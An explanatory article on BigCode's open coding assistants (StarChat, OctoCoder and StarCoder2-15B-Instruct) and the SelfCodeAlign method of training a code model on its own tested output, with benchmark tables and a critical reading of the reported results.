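# BigCode's coding assistants: StarChat, StarCoder2-Instruct and self-alignment

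## StarChat and OctoCoder: the first assistants, 2023

BigCode is an open research collaboration that builds language models for writing software. Two companies lead it: Hugging Face, which runs a widely used site for sharing AI models, and ServiceNow, which sells business software. By 2023 it had more than 600 members from universities and industry laboratories. Its best-known models are StarCoder, from May 2023, and StarCoder2, from 2024. Both continue code or text that someone has begun, and since 2023 several projects have tried to turn them into assistants that respond to requests. The first were StarChat and OctoCoder, in 2023. StarCoder2-15B-Instruct followed in 2024 and was trained on exercises that its own base model had generated and tested.

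A *base model* has learned only to continue text or code. *Instruction tuning* briefly trains it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, after which it tends to answer a request rather than extend it. People can write these pairs, or developers can collect them from another model, usually a stronger one, which is called *distillation*. In 2023 the obvious source was a *closed model* such as OpenAI's GPT-4, which OpenAI offers only as a service, without releasing the weights or training data. In *self-alignment*, the base model generates the pairs itself. "Alignment" here means little more than learning to follow instructions. Elsewhere the word also covers teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and StarChat's developers used it that way when they removed the "alignment" from their data.

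### Prompting a base model

*StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) describes two models, each with 15.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BigCode trained StarCoderBase on a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in more than 80 programming languages, along with bug discussions, notebooks and records of code changes from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. StarCoder is the same model trained on another 35 billion tokens of Python. The code came from The Stack, a collection that BigCode had limited to code under permissive licences, which let anyone reuse it. Programmers could withdraw their own code from the collection. BigCode released both models free of charge, including for commercial use, under a licence that forbids certain harmful uses.

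A model with this training treats a request as a document to continue. In its model card for StarCoder, BigCode warns that commands such as "Write a function that computes the square root" do not work well. A programmer can instead start the document, for example by typing the first line of a function and a comment on its purpose, and StarCoder supplies the rest.

Li and colleagues found that users could also instruct the model by using the formats of its training data. In each GitHub code change, they had used markers to separate the old code, the programmer's message, and the new code. A user could therefore supply the first line of a Fibonacci function with the message "add type hints to function", and the model would produce the line with types added. This is a limited form of instruction following, because the user has to know the format.

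Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. In HumanEval, the usual test in this field, a model writes 164 Python functions from short descriptions. Its pass@1 score is the share it gets right on the first attempt, as checked by test programs. BigCode lists StarCoder's pass@1 as 33.6% on the unmodified problems and 40.8% with a helpful prompt.

The first remedy needed no training. Li and colleagues borrowed a long prompt from the AI company Anthropic that describes a polite and knowledgeable assistant, then gives sample conversations between that assistant and various people. They added programming conversations about writing test cases, reading a table of salaries, and translating a line of Python into Java, and the result became the "Tech Assistant" prompt. The user's question goes at the end, followed by the label for the assistant's turn. StarCoder then continues the document, and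 the most likely continuation is the sort of thing such an assistant would write. The answer becomes part of the prompt for the next turn.

The researchers were surprised that the assistant worked without instruction tuning, and called the result "somewhat capable yet brittle." It sometimes gave wrong solutions or wrong facts, and it could be offensive. In one of their published samples, the user asks for the prime numbers between 20 and 30, and the assistant gives a program to find them instead of the answer, 23 and 29.

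A model that picks up its role from this prompt also learns from at least one bad example. In a debugging dialogue, the assistant tries to fix a factorial function by changing its starting value from 0 to 1. But the loop still multiplies by zero on its first step, so the function returns 0 for every positive number.

### StarChat Alpha

On 9 May 2023 BigCode (2023) announced a version of StarCoder tuned for conversation. Hugging Face's H4 team published it as StarChat Alpha, and the training code went into BigCode's public repository. Lewis Tunstall, Nathan Lambert and colleagues explained the method in a launch post, *Creating a Coding Assistant with StarCoder*. Easemob, a Chinese software company, carries a close retelling of the post. The post's main objection to the prompt was the computation it required. Anthropic's original is up to 6,000 tokens long, and the model has to process such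 a prompt at every turn. Tuning the model on dialogues makes the long prompt unnecessary.

According to the launch post, the dialogues came from OpenAssistant, a collection in which volunteers wrote both the user's and the assistant's messages. Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat Alpha* also lists Dolly, about 15,000 instructions and answers written by employees of the data company Databricks. The team kept only the English conversations from OpenAssistant, about 21,000 of them, to stay close to the data StarCoderBase had already been trained on.

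Very little of this concerned programming. The first dialogue in the training set is about whether a society could do without law, and Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023) later reported in *OctoPack* that only 0.9% of OpenAssistant samples contained any code. So the tuning could teach StarCoderBase how a conversation goes, but its knowledge of programming had to come from pretraining. Tunstall and colleagues suggested that the method may have worked because the pretraining data included GitHub discussions, which are full of ordinary prose.

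StarChat marks the parts of a dialogue with four special tokens, in a style that OpenAI had introduced. One opens the system message, which describes the assistant. Two more open the user's and the assistant's turns, and the fourth closes a turn. These tokens appear nowhere in ordinary text, so a program can halt the model as soon as it produces the closing one. The Tech Assistant prompt instead puts "Human:" and "Assistant:" before each turn. A model trained on text in that format continues past its answer and generates the user's next question, so developers need extra software to cut it off.

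Training normally penalises a model for every token it predicts badly. The team's code also used the markers to find the user's turns and exclude them from this penalty. The model still read the questions, but it was trained only to predict the replies, which are what it has to produce in use.

The run took about 45 minutes on eight high-end graphics processors, or six processor-hours. BigCode reports that the base model's original training took 320,256 processor-hours.

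Tunstall and colleagues tested the tuned model on four general benchmarks, including school science questions and a test of common sense. It improved, but the gains did not reflect its ability to converse. They then assembled 115 programming prompts, mostly about Python, with ChatGPT's help. Three quarters were requests for code, and the rest were requests for comments on faulty code. ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 8, and the tuned model outscored its base on 110 of the 115 prompts (95.6%).

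That is a wide margin, but over a weak opponent, since base models are bad at this. The scoring was not very reliable either. When prompted for a function that reverses a string, StarChat gave a workable method, while the base model rambled and never finished the task. GPT-4 gave the base model 4 and StarChat 7. ChatGPT gave the base model 8 and StarChat 7, even though it described StarChat's answer as more accurate in its written comments. The team published this example and concluded that they had much to learn about calibrating such scores. Running the answers against tests, as HumanEval does, would have given firmer evidence.

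StarChat Alpha had no preference training, the usual next stage for a commercial assistant. In that stage, people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. Hugging Face warned that StarChat Alpha might therefore produce "problematic content" and recommended it only for education and research.

### StarChat Beta and the "uncensored" data

The second model used a different base, StarCoderPlus, which BigCode describes as StarCoderBase with further training on English web text. It was also tuned on different data, an "uncensored" version of a subset of OpenAssistant. In some of the replies that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant, the assistant declines a request or lectures the user, and a model tuned on such replies learns to do the same. To filter them out, the team Hugging Face credits with StarChat reused a script that the developer Eric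 Hartford had shared for cleaning another chatbot's training data.

Hugging Face's *Model Card for StarChat-β* says that removing the data's "in-built alignment" raised the model's score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the company's public ranking of open models, and made it more helpful at coding tasks. The card adds that the removal also left the model "likely to generate problematic text when prompted to do so", and so fit only for education and research. Like Alpha, it had no preference training, which might have restored some restraint.

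The claimed benefit is plausible, because a model trained on many refusals may also refuse harmless requests. But the card has no figures for either effect, and in the thread *"Uncensoring" vs gen quality* on the model's discussion page, the user ocramz asked where the experiments were. Comparing Beta with Alpha would not settle the matter, because the base model also changed. The leaderboard is also an odd way to evaluate an assistant, since the same team had just found general benchmarks a poor guide to how well a model converses.

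The card includes a full training log. The developers went through the data six times, in 90 updates, and after each pass measured the *loss* on held-out dialogues. Loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Loss on the training dialogues fell with every pass, from 1.532 to 0.567, while loss on the held-out dialogues was 1.286, 1.262, 1.285, 1.327, 1.399 and 1.472 after the six passes. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct next token in a held-out dialogue therefore peaked at about 28% after the second pass and fell to 23% by the sixth, while on the training dialogues it rose to 57%.

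This is overfitting, meaning that the model increasingly memorised its examples from the third pass on. The final model may not have given worse answers than the one after two passes, because loss measures how well a model predicts one particular person's wording, and an answer can be good in other words. Still, neither the log nor any test of the answers reported in the card shows that six passes were better than two.

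Users had mixed results with StarChat. In the thread *Conversation derails after a certain number of tokens (?)*, one user was impressed by its explanations of obscure programming topics but found that long conversations went "completely off the rails", as the model became flippant and used many emoji. Another user got an answer that drifted into Spanish. Hugging Face warned that the model might invent web addresses and write code that was insecure or didn't run. The European Open Source AI Index's *StarChat* entry lists StarCoder2-15B as the base model of a later version, StarChat2.

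### OctoCoder

The StarChat models learned to converse from data that was almost entirely unrelated to code. In August 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues, also working within BigCode, looked for instructions about code. They wanted to avoid the outputs of closed models, partly for legal reasons, and found instructions in Git, the system most programmers use to track changes. Each saved change, or *commit*, comes with a short message from the programmer. A message such as "Fix off-by-one error" can be read as an instruction and paired with the code before and after the fix.

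The team collected 4 terabytes of commits in 350 programming languages, keeping only single-file commits under commercially friendly licences. Most commit messages make poor instructions, so the team then applied a stricter filter, keeping messages that began with a capitalised command such as "Verify", had more than one word and did not refer to anything outside the commit. That left 742,273 examples, and the team used a random 5,000 of them for tuning. They added 8,587 samples from OpenAssistant after removing what they called "moralizing" answers, much as StarChat Beta's developers had. OctoCoder is StarCoder tuned on this mixture.

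To test it, Muennighoff and colleagues extended HumanEval from one task to three. The first is the original task of writing a function from its description. For the second, they inserted a bug by hand into each of the 164 solutions, and the model has to repair the function so that it passes its tests. The third asks the model to explain a working function. Explanations are hard to mark automatically, so they gave each one back to the same model, without the code, and had it write the function again. If the new function passes the tests, the explanation counts as good. A length limit and a check for copied code prevent the model from including the solution in its explanation.

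These are the pass@1 scores for Python, in per cent:

| Task | StarCoder | StarChat Beta | OctoCoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | 33.6 | 33.5 | 46.2 |
| Explaining code | 0.0 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| Fixing code | 8.7 | 18.1 | 30.4 |

StarCoder scored zero because it produced more code when asked for an explanation, and the researchers disqualified any model that offered no explanation in the first ten answers they inspected. The score therefore doesn't measure how well StarCoder could have explained code. Training on dialogues made a large difference for StarChat on this task, even though the dialogues were off-topic. StarChat Beta might have done better still with shorter explanations, since they often exceeded the length limit and were cut off.

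StarChat Beta seems no better than StarCoder at writing code, but I would not put much weight on that comparison. StarCoder had extra training in Python, while StarChat Beta's base had extra English instead, so Beta may have started from a lower score and caught up. StarCoder was also tested in its natural mode, completing a function from its first line, while the tuned models received an explicit instruction. The scores for fixing code are less favourable to StarChat Beta outside Python. In C++ it repaired 8.2% of the functions, compared with StarCoder's 15.6%, and it also trailed in Go and Rust.

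OctoCoder's gains are easier to interpret because it shares StarCoder's base. Tuning on fewer than 14,000 examples raised all three scores, and the researchers found that the commits were critical for fixing code. About a fifth of the commits are bug fixes, and they show the model how to make a small change without altering the rest of the code. On writing Python, OctoCoder still scored 11 points below WizardCoder, a model of similar size trained on OpenAI outputs. OctoCoder scored slightly higher on explaining code and slightly lower on fixing it. GPT-4 beat both by a wide margin on every task, scoring 86.6% on writing.

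Muennighoff and colleagues compared four sources of tuning data, including commits and examples generated by StarCoder itself. For the latter, they used Self-Instruct, a method in which a model generates both new tasks and their answers, to produce 5,003 examples in 12 programming languages. All four sources improved code writing by similar amounts. But every answer in the self-generated set was code, so the model tuned on it replied with code whatever the question and explained functions as poorly as untuned StarCoder. It also fixed far fewer bugs than a model tuned on commits. Commits and OpenAssistant together gave the best average across the three tasks, 23 points above untuned StarCoder, and the final model used no self-generated examples. In 2024, BigCode returned to code writing, the one task on which those examples had done about as well as data written by people.

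## How StarCoder2-15B-Instruct was trained on its own output, 2024

On 29 April 2024 Hugging Face published the announcement of StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, an assistant built on the 15-billion-parameter version of StarCoder2. The developers warned in BigCode's *starcoder2 15b* model card that the base model, like StarCoder, was weak at following plain commands. To fix this, a team from BigCode and several American universities had StarCoder2-15B write about 50,000 programming exercises with answers, then trained the same model on them.

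BigCode's 2023 trial of self-generated examples used Self-Instruct. In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024) argue that this method lacked a way to keep tasks varied and a check on the answers. Their pipeline draws task ideas from real code and runs every answer against tests.

*SelfCodeAlign*, which appeared in October 2024, describes a revised version of the pipeline that produced the April model. The counts of seed functions and the 21 worked examples come from this later paper, so the April run may have differed a little. The sampling and training settings come from BigCode's documentation of the April model.

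### Seed functions

A model asked to invent thousands of exercises tends to repeat the same few ideas, so the pipeline shows it a different piece of public code each time, called a *seed function*. Wei and colleagues took the seeds from The Stack, the collection that BigCode had used to train StarCoder. They extracted every free-standing Python function with a docstring, a description that the programmer writes at the top of the function. Only about a fifth of Python functions have one, but they still collected 5,359,051 functions. A function cut out of its file loses the lines that load outside libraries, so they used a tool to guess those lines.

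They then discarded most of the functions. They used Pyright, a program that checks code without running it, to remove functions that mixed up data types or used undefined names. They also removed functions that return no value, because a test usually compares a returned value with an expected one. Finally, they removed any function that contained the text of a problem or solution from the team's benchmarks. This last check looks for exact text, so a reworded benchmark problem could get through.

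The team used StarCoder2-15B itself for part of the filtering. They asked it, yes or no, whether each docstring was poor, and removed the functions whose docstrings it judged poor. This filter was not very strict, since one function that passed has "tensor" misspelled in its docstring.

The last filter removed near-duplicates. Wei and colleagues estimated the Jaccard similarity of pairs of functions, which is the number of text fragments the two share divided by the number of distinct fragments in both. They grouped functions with a similarity of at least 0.5 and kept one from each group. This left 248,934 functions, fewer than one in twenty of the initial set.

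### From a function to a tested answer

Each step of the pipeline gives the base model a document to continue, as the Tech Assistant prompt did for StarCoder. Wei and colleagues designed 21 worked examples for these prompts. Each example contains a seed function, its properties (including the concepts it uses), a task, a response and tests. A prompt contains a few examples followed by an incomplete new case, and the model writes the next item.

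According to BigCode's instructions for the April pipeline, copied on Ecosyste.ms' *SelfCodeAlign* page, the model first sees eight examples and a new seed, and lists the programming concepts in that seed, such as "string manipulation" or "exception handling". It then sees eight examples again and writes a task based on the concepts. The later paper adds a randomly chosen difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and type of program (a function, a class or a whole program), so that similar concepts can lead to different tasks.

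The third step uses one example. For each task, the model writes ten responses, usually code with some explanation, and follows each with tests of its code.

All three steps use a *temperature* of 0.7. A language model gives every possible next token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and picks it with a probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. A token that is twice as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely at 0.7. The ten responses therefore still differ, but they tend to contain fewer unlikely tokens than they would at a temperature of 1.

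Finally, the pipeline runs each response with its tests in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage. It discards any response that fails a test, then randomly picks one of the passing responses to each task.

BigCode released the data from every step, so outsiders can see what each one did. According to the file names, about 500,000 responses passed, and about 50,000 pairs remained after BigCode removed duplicates. If every seed had led to one task, the model would have written about 2.5 million responses, and about a fifth of them would have passed.

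*SelfCodeAlign* includes an example of the process going well. The seed is a tiny function that takes an email address and returns "www." followed by the domain. The model listed three concepts: extracting domains from email addresses, manipulating URLs, and manipulating strings. It then wrote a much larger task, which was to write a class called `EmailProcessor` that extracts a domain, splits a URL into its components, searches text for a pattern, and checks that a URL is valid and will open in a browser.

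The response and the tests are sound. One test splits a URL with a port number and checks all four components, and another checks that the class rejects text that is not a URL. But the method that opens the browser has no test, only a comment describing it as untestable, so even in a good example the filter checked only part of the answer.

### What the tests miss

Another example in the paper has an error in the task itself, which is to write a function, `count_substring_iterative`, that counts the *non-overlapping* occurrences of one string in another. According to the task, which Wei and colleagues print without comment, the function should find "aba" three times in "abababa". The right answer is 2. The string "aba" starts at the first, third and fifth letters, but the middle occurrence shares a letter with each of the other two, so at most two of the three can count.

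The model's code checks for a match at every letter and counts overlapping ones, so it returns 3. A correct program would skip to the end of each match before searching again. The wrong code still passes all three of the model's tests. The first test uses the example from the task, with 3 as the expected answer. The other two count "ll" in "hello" and "iss" in "mississippi", where no matches overlap and both methods give the same answer.

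A correct response might have fared worse. It would have returned 2, failed any test copied from the task, and been thrown away.

Execution filtering shows only that the code and the tests agree. Agreement is good evidence that the code is correct when mistakes in the two are independent, because a faulty test would have to expect the same wrong value that the faulty code returns. But here the same model writes the task, the code and then the tests, with the code already in its context, so a misunderstanding at any stage can carry over to the next. Making ten attempts doesn't help much when the error is in the task, since all ten start from it.

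Tests can also be correct but too few. In another of the paper's examples, the task is to split text at a given delimiter. The model's function compares the delimiter with one character at a time. This works for "#", and the tests use only that and an empty delimiter. With a two-character delimiter, the function returns an empty list.

The tests check the code but not the explanations. Given a seed that counts the letters in a word, StarCoder2-15B wrote an almost identical task and solved it correctly. It then explained that the solution used a `count()` method from Python's `collections` module, when the code used the built-in string method. The response passes the tests, and a model trained on it would learn the false explanation along with the code.

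Some mistakes instead eliminate usable answers. One test in the paper looks up "green" in a small dictionary and requires the result "grape", but the dictionary has no entry for grapes, so no correct program could pass. This kind of error is less harmful because the pipeline only loses an example, and the model doesn't learn anything false.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the generated tests may be wrong, though they do not say which of their printed examples ended up in a training set. One score suggests that the April model, StarCoder2-15B-Instruct, had trouble writing correct tests. In part of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming contests, a model must predict the correct output for a given input, as it must when writing a test. Even after tuning, StarCoder2-15B-Instruct got only 29.8% of these predictions right. Contest problems are harder than most of the pipeline's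 exercises, so the model's own tests were probably right more often than that.

### Training and scores

BigCode trained StarCoder2-15B on the final set four times, in batches of 64 pairs, for a total of about 3,100 updates. It cut off examples at 1,280 tokens. The training ran on a single A100, a graphics processor for data centres. Using one processor was cheap, but it was also necessary, at least in the later experiments, because Wei and colleagues found that splitting the work between processors took extra memory and the model no longer fitted.

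Generating the data takes longer than training on it. In a smaller run of the later pipeline, StarCoder2-15B processed 37,000 seeds in 12 hours on four A100s and produced 15,000 usable pairs. Training on those pairs took two and a half hours. At the same rate, generating data from the full set of seeds would take a little over three days.

The tuned model's scores come from its model card, by Wei, Cassano and colleagues, in *StarCoder2-Instruct*. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. MBPP+ consists of other short Python problems, also with extra tests, and DS-1000 of 1,000 data-science tasks. All scores are pass@1, in per cent:

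| Benchmark | StarCoder2-15B | StarCoder2-15B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 46.3 | 72.6 |
| HumanEval+ | 37.8 | 63.4 |
| MBPP+ | 53.1 | 61.2 |
| DS-1000 | 38.9 | 40.6 |

The model went from solving 76 problems on HumanEval to solving 119, a gain of 43. On HumanEval+, which has stricter tests, both scores are lower but the gain is almost the same, at 42. So the improvement does not come from sloppy solutions that pass only because the tests are weak.

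The exercises came from self-contained Python functions, like those in HumanEval. In DS-1000, a model has to complete a partly written program that uses libraries such as pandas. A base model can already complete code this way, and the exercises gave it little extra practice, which may be why the DS-1000 score rose by less than two points.

In *SelfCodeAlign*, Wei and colleagues point out that StarCoder2-15B-Instruct scores 72.6% on HumanEval, above the 72.0% of CodeLlama-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with more than four times as many parameters. The difference is one problem in 164. Meta's model leads on the stricter tests, with 65.2% on HumanEval+, three problems ahead, and 61.7% on MBPP+, half a point ahead. It would be fairer to call the two models level, which is still a good result for the smaller one. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of self-generated data, because Meta's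 training data included solutions and tests that the base Code Llama wrote for problems generated by another Meta model.

BigCode designed StarCoder2-15B-Instruct to answer one coding request at a time, without conversation, whereas StarChat had been trained on conversation rather than code. The new model's training concentrated on Python code that tests could check, and BigCode warns that it may do less well in other languages or on other kinds of programming. It may also fail to follow instructions about the format of its answer, in which case BigCode suggests writing the first words of the answer for it or including an example in the request.

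Open models have since been trained for much larger tasks. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (IQuest Coder Team, 2026) describes models of up to 40 billion parameters that train on sequences of up to 128,000 tokens, a hundred times the limit for StarCoder2-15B-Instruct. Their training data include whole repositories and records of AI agents issuing commands, reading the errors and trying again. The team tests the models on agentic software engineering, where a model must navigate and change a large project, and lists StarCoder2 among the older baselines. The team still checks training examples by running code, but "frontier LLMs" write the examples. It also uses test results as a reward in reinforcement learning, so the model also learns from failed attempts. The 2024 pipeline discarded failed attempts, although Wei and colleagues had suggested using them in this way.

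### What "self-alignment" means here

The term "self-alignment" has a broader meaning elsewhere. In Self-Align, which Sun and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model also generates its own instructions and responses, but the developers first write principles that steer it towards the responses they want. These principles can cover anything the developers care about, including honesty and when to refuse a request.

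Wei and colleagues took their sampling temperature from Self-Align but left out its principles. A response qualifies for training if its code passes its tests, even if the program is harmful. No step trains the model on values or refusals. BigCode therefore warns that StarCoder2-15B-Instruct inherits the biases and risks of its base model.

The "self" in the name needs some qualification too. According to the model card, the training involved no "human annotations", while the abstract of *SelfCodeAlign* rules out only "extensive" ones. The later wording is more accurate, because the worked examples pair tasks with exemplary answers, which is what human annotators usually produce for instruction tuning. The later version used only 21 examples, but they appeared in the prompts throughout and showed the model what a good task, response and test look like.

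People also wrote the seeds, each of which pairs a programmer's code with that programmer's description of it. The filters favoured well-documented functions. The seeds are not annotations in the usual sense, because nobody wrote them as training data for an assistant, but the variety of the exercises depends on them. The claim does hold for the final set of about 50,000 pairs, since StarCoder2-15B generated both the tasks and the answers.

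## What the SelfCodeAlign experiments show

StarCoder2-15B-Instruct was a single model, so its scores could not show whether the method would work on other base models or which steps of the pipeline mattered. Wei and colleagues addressed both questions in the October 2024 paper, presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They also compared self-generated data with data from stronger models, including GPT-4o, with more mixed results than the abstract suggests.

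### Results on CodeQwen

For the main test, Wei and colleagues used CodeQwen1.5-7B, a base model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about half as many parameters as StarCoder2-15B. The model generated 74,000 pairs, and the team tuned it on them. They also tuned a second copy on OctoPack's data, the mixture of commits and conversations behind OctoCoder. Alibaba's own chat version, whose tuning data the company has not disclosed, gives some idea of what the base model could reach. The scores are pass@1, in per cent:

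| Benchmark | Base | OctoPack data | Self-generated data | Alibaba's chat version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval+ | 45.7 | 50.6 | 67.1 | 77.7 |
| MBPP+ | 60.2 | 63.2 | 65.2 | 67.2 |
| EvoEval | 36.2 | 42.2 | 43.6 | 48.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 19.3 | 19.3 | 22.4 | 23.2 |
| ClassEval, whole classes | 23.0 | 21.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| ClassEval, single methods | 52.8 | 45.2 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| DS-1000 | 32.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 | 47.1 |
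| CanItEdit | 38.4 | 36.5 | 39.0 | 39.9 |

The EvoEval scores cover 500 of the benchmark's 828 problems, all of which GPT-4 made by altering HumanEval problems. The LiveCodeBench scores cover contest problems from September 2023 onwards. In ClassEval, a model fills in the skeleton of a Python class, and in CanItEdit, it changes an existing file as instructed.

On HumanEval+ the tuned model solved 110 problems, 35 more than the base model. No other benchmark shows a gain of that size. The score for single methods fell slightly, by about one method in 410, and the score for code editing rose by only 0.6 points. In editing, the model got better at fixing bugs and improving existing features, but its score for adding features dropped from 45.6% to 42.4%. So Wei and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their introduction that SelfCodeAlign significantly improves on the base model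 in all tasks.

CodeQwen did better on every benchmark when tuned on self-generated data than on OctoPack's. But the lead was 16.5 points on HumanEval+ and only 1.4 on EvoEval, which is made of altered HumanEval problems. Harder problems can't easily explain the smaller lead, because even in EvoEval's "subtle" category, where the changes are small, the two tuned models solved 60 and 59 problems out of 100. One possibility is that CodeQwen's original training data included HumanEval's problems, or close copies, and that tuning the model on its own output made this knowledge easier to use. Wei and colleagues removed benchmark text from the seeds, but they had no control over what Alibaba had trained the base model on. Whatever the reason, the HumanEval+ result probably exaggerates how much the method improves a model's programming.

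### Which steps mattered

To test the pipeline's steps, Wei and colleagues used a random sample of 37,000 seed functions, from which CodeQwen produced about 16,000 usable pairs. They then changed one step at a time and tuned the model again:

| Training data | HumanEval+ (%) | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 45.7 | 75 |
| Only responses that failed their tests | 57.9 | 95 |
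| Random responses, tests ignored | 61.6 | 101 |
| Only responses that passed (the normal pipeline) | 65.2 | 107 |
| Tasks written directly from seeds, without concepts | 59.8 | 98 |
| Random code snippets as seeds | 64.0 | 105 |

The model trained on the normal pipeline's data solved only three fewer problems here than with the full 74,000 pairs, so almost five times as much data made little difference. Increasing the number of random responses from 15,600 to 27,700 left the score at 61.6%.

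Execution filtering helped. The model solved six more problems when trained on passing responses than when trained on random ones, of which about a quarter passed. Skipping the concept step lowered the score more than skipping the filter did. Wei and colleagues suggest that a prompt pairing a raw function with a task looks unlike anything in ordinary text, so the model writes worse tasks from it. Carefully selecting seed functions gained only two problems over using random snippets. This is very weak evidence that the selection helps, because the paper gives a single score for each condition and another training run could easily shift a score by a problem or two.

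The most surprising result is that training on failing responses gained the model 12.2 points, compared with 19.5 for passing ones. Much of the gain may come from learning to respond to an instruction at all, which even a faulty program can demonstrate, but no experiment in the paper separates this from learning to program. A failing response may also contain mostly sound code, and some responses failed only because the model had written a bad test.

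Learning to respond to instructions can't be the whole explanation either, because OctoPack's data also consists of instructions and responses, and it added only 4.9 points. The content or style of CodeQwen's own examples must also have mattered, even when their code was wrong.

A later experiment fits the interpretation that failing examples mainly teach a model how to respond. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 300 solutions to introductory contest problems to teach it what an answer should look like. They then trained it on 1,300 of its own solutions to further problems, checked with the contest's tests rather than tests the model had written. Training on solutions that passed every test raised its pass@1 by 5.2 points, while training on valid Python solutions that failed at least one test changed it by −0.1.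 The model and problems differ from those in SelfCodeAlign.

### Self-generated data or a teacher's

Wei and colleagues ran the same pipeline with five base models, then tuned the models on their own data and on one another's. The teacher in each pairing supplied everything, including the tasks. Every model improved on its own data, by between 8.0 and 21.4 points on HumanEval+. Whether it would have improved more with a stronger teacher is less clear. In ten of the pairings, the teacher has a higher base score than the model it teaches. The table lists these by the size of the teacher's lead, with the better HumanEval+ result in bold:

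| Teacher's lead in base score (points) | Model tuned | Teacher | Score on own data (%) | Score on teacher's data (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | CodeQwen1.5-7B | **65.9** | 62.2 |
| 1.9 | StarCoder2-3B | Llama-3-8B | **35.4** | 34.1 |
| 6.7 | StarCoder2-15B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | **55.5** | 53.0 |
| 7.9 | StarCoder2-15B | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 55.5 | **57.3** |
| 8.5 | Llama-3-8B | StarCoder2-15B | **42.7** | 40.2 |
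| 10.4 | StarCoder2-3B | StarCoder2-15B | 35.4 | **39.0** |
| 15.2 | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | **42.7** | 41.5 |
| 16.4 | Llama-3-8B | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 42.7 | **43.3** |
| 17.1 | StarCoder2-3B | DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 35.4 | **42.1** |
| 18.3 | StarCoder2-3B | CodeQwen1.5-7B | 35.4 | **40.2** |

The model scored higher when trained on its own data than on the teacher's in five of these ten pairings, and lower in the other five. BigCode's StarCoder2-15B scored 55.5% with its own data and 57.3% with CodeQwen's, a difference of three problems.

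Wei and colleagues explain the split with two opposing effects. A model learns more easily from text like its own, which it already assigns a high probability, whereas a teacher's text may differ in style and approach. But data from a much stronger teacher is good enough to make up for this. The base scores fit that account loosely. Self-generated data gave better results in all three pairings where the teacher's base score was less than 7 points higher, and the teacher's data did so in all three where it was more than 16 points higher. In the four pairings between those limits, each did better twice.

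CodeQwen's results give better evidence for the first effect. It scored 57.9% after training on its own responses that had failed their tests. Training on responses that had passed gave 56.1% when they came from StarCoder2-15B, 54.9% from Llama-3-8B and 48.8% from StarCoder2-3B, though those from DeepSeek-Coder-33B gave 59.1%. Training on its own faulty code apparently helped CodeQwen more than training on correct code from a clearly weaker model.

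The experiments varied the learning rate and the size of the dataset as well as the source of the data. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. Wei and colleagues used 0.00001 for a model's own data and 0.00002 for another model's, and report that each setting worked best for its kind of data. That seems a reasonable choice, but the scores therefore don't isolate the effect of the data alone. The datasets ranged from 11,000 to 16,000 pairs, and all five wins for self-generated data were by six problems or fewer. It seems fair to conclude that a model can do without a teacher that is only slightly stronger, but these experiments give no reason to reject a much stronger one.

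### The comparison with GPT-4o

The teachers above were all base models. For many developers the practical alternative is a closed model, so Wei and colleagues also tuned CodeQwen on three sets of 74,000 examples from OpenAI's models. Two were existing sets made with GPT-3.5. With Evol-Instruct, which repeatedly rewrites tasks to make them harder, CodeQwen scored 59.1% on HumanEval+. With OSS-Instruct, which turns snippets of public code into tasks and inspired SelfCodeAlign's approach, it scored 61.6%.

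For the third set, GPT-4o answered the tasks that CodeQwen had written for itself. Tuning on these answers gave 65.9%, compared with 67.1% for CodeQwen's own answers. The difference is two problems out of 164, though the paper's abstract presents it as self-alignment outperforming distillation from GPT-4o.

The two sets of answers were also selected differently. CodeQwen made several attempts at each task, and the pipeline kept one that passed its tests. GPT-4o made one attempt, at temperature 0, and nobody ran its code before training. A comparison without filtering on either side would probably have favoured GPT-4o. In the smaller experiment, training on CodeQwen's unfiltered responses gave a score of 61.6%, which is seven fewer problems solved than with GPT-4o's. That experiment used a smaller dataset, but dataset size had made no difference when the team varied it.

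The choice of tasks also favored CodeQwen. The pipeline keeps a task only if CodeQwen has produced a response that passes tests it wrote itself, so GPT-4o was answering exercises that CodeQwen could apparently already do. This left out the problems CodeQwen could not solve, where a strong teacher is most useful.

The SelfCodeAlign results support the claim that, on tasks within its reach, a 7-billion-parameter model can learn about as well from its own tested answers as from GPT-4o's unchecked ones. Wei and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that a weaker model with more computation spent on checking can produce better responses than a stronger one. To find out whether distillation is worse, they would have had to test GPT-4o's answers in the same way and include harder tasks.

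### Training on its own output repeatedly

Each model in SelfCodeAlign trained on its own data only once. If a model then wrote new exercises and trained on those, its mistakes might accumulate. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, tested this kind of loop on four small code models. In each of five rounds, the current model generated code from a fixed set of prompts, and the researchers trained it on 5,000 selected samples. Some runs used every sample, while others kept only code that compiled, code that met limits on length and repetition, or the quarter that the model rated best.

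All four models ended below their starting scores on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ under every rule. StarCoder2-3B fell from 27.4% to 10.4% on HumanEval+ without filtering, and to between 8.5% and 12.2% with filtering.

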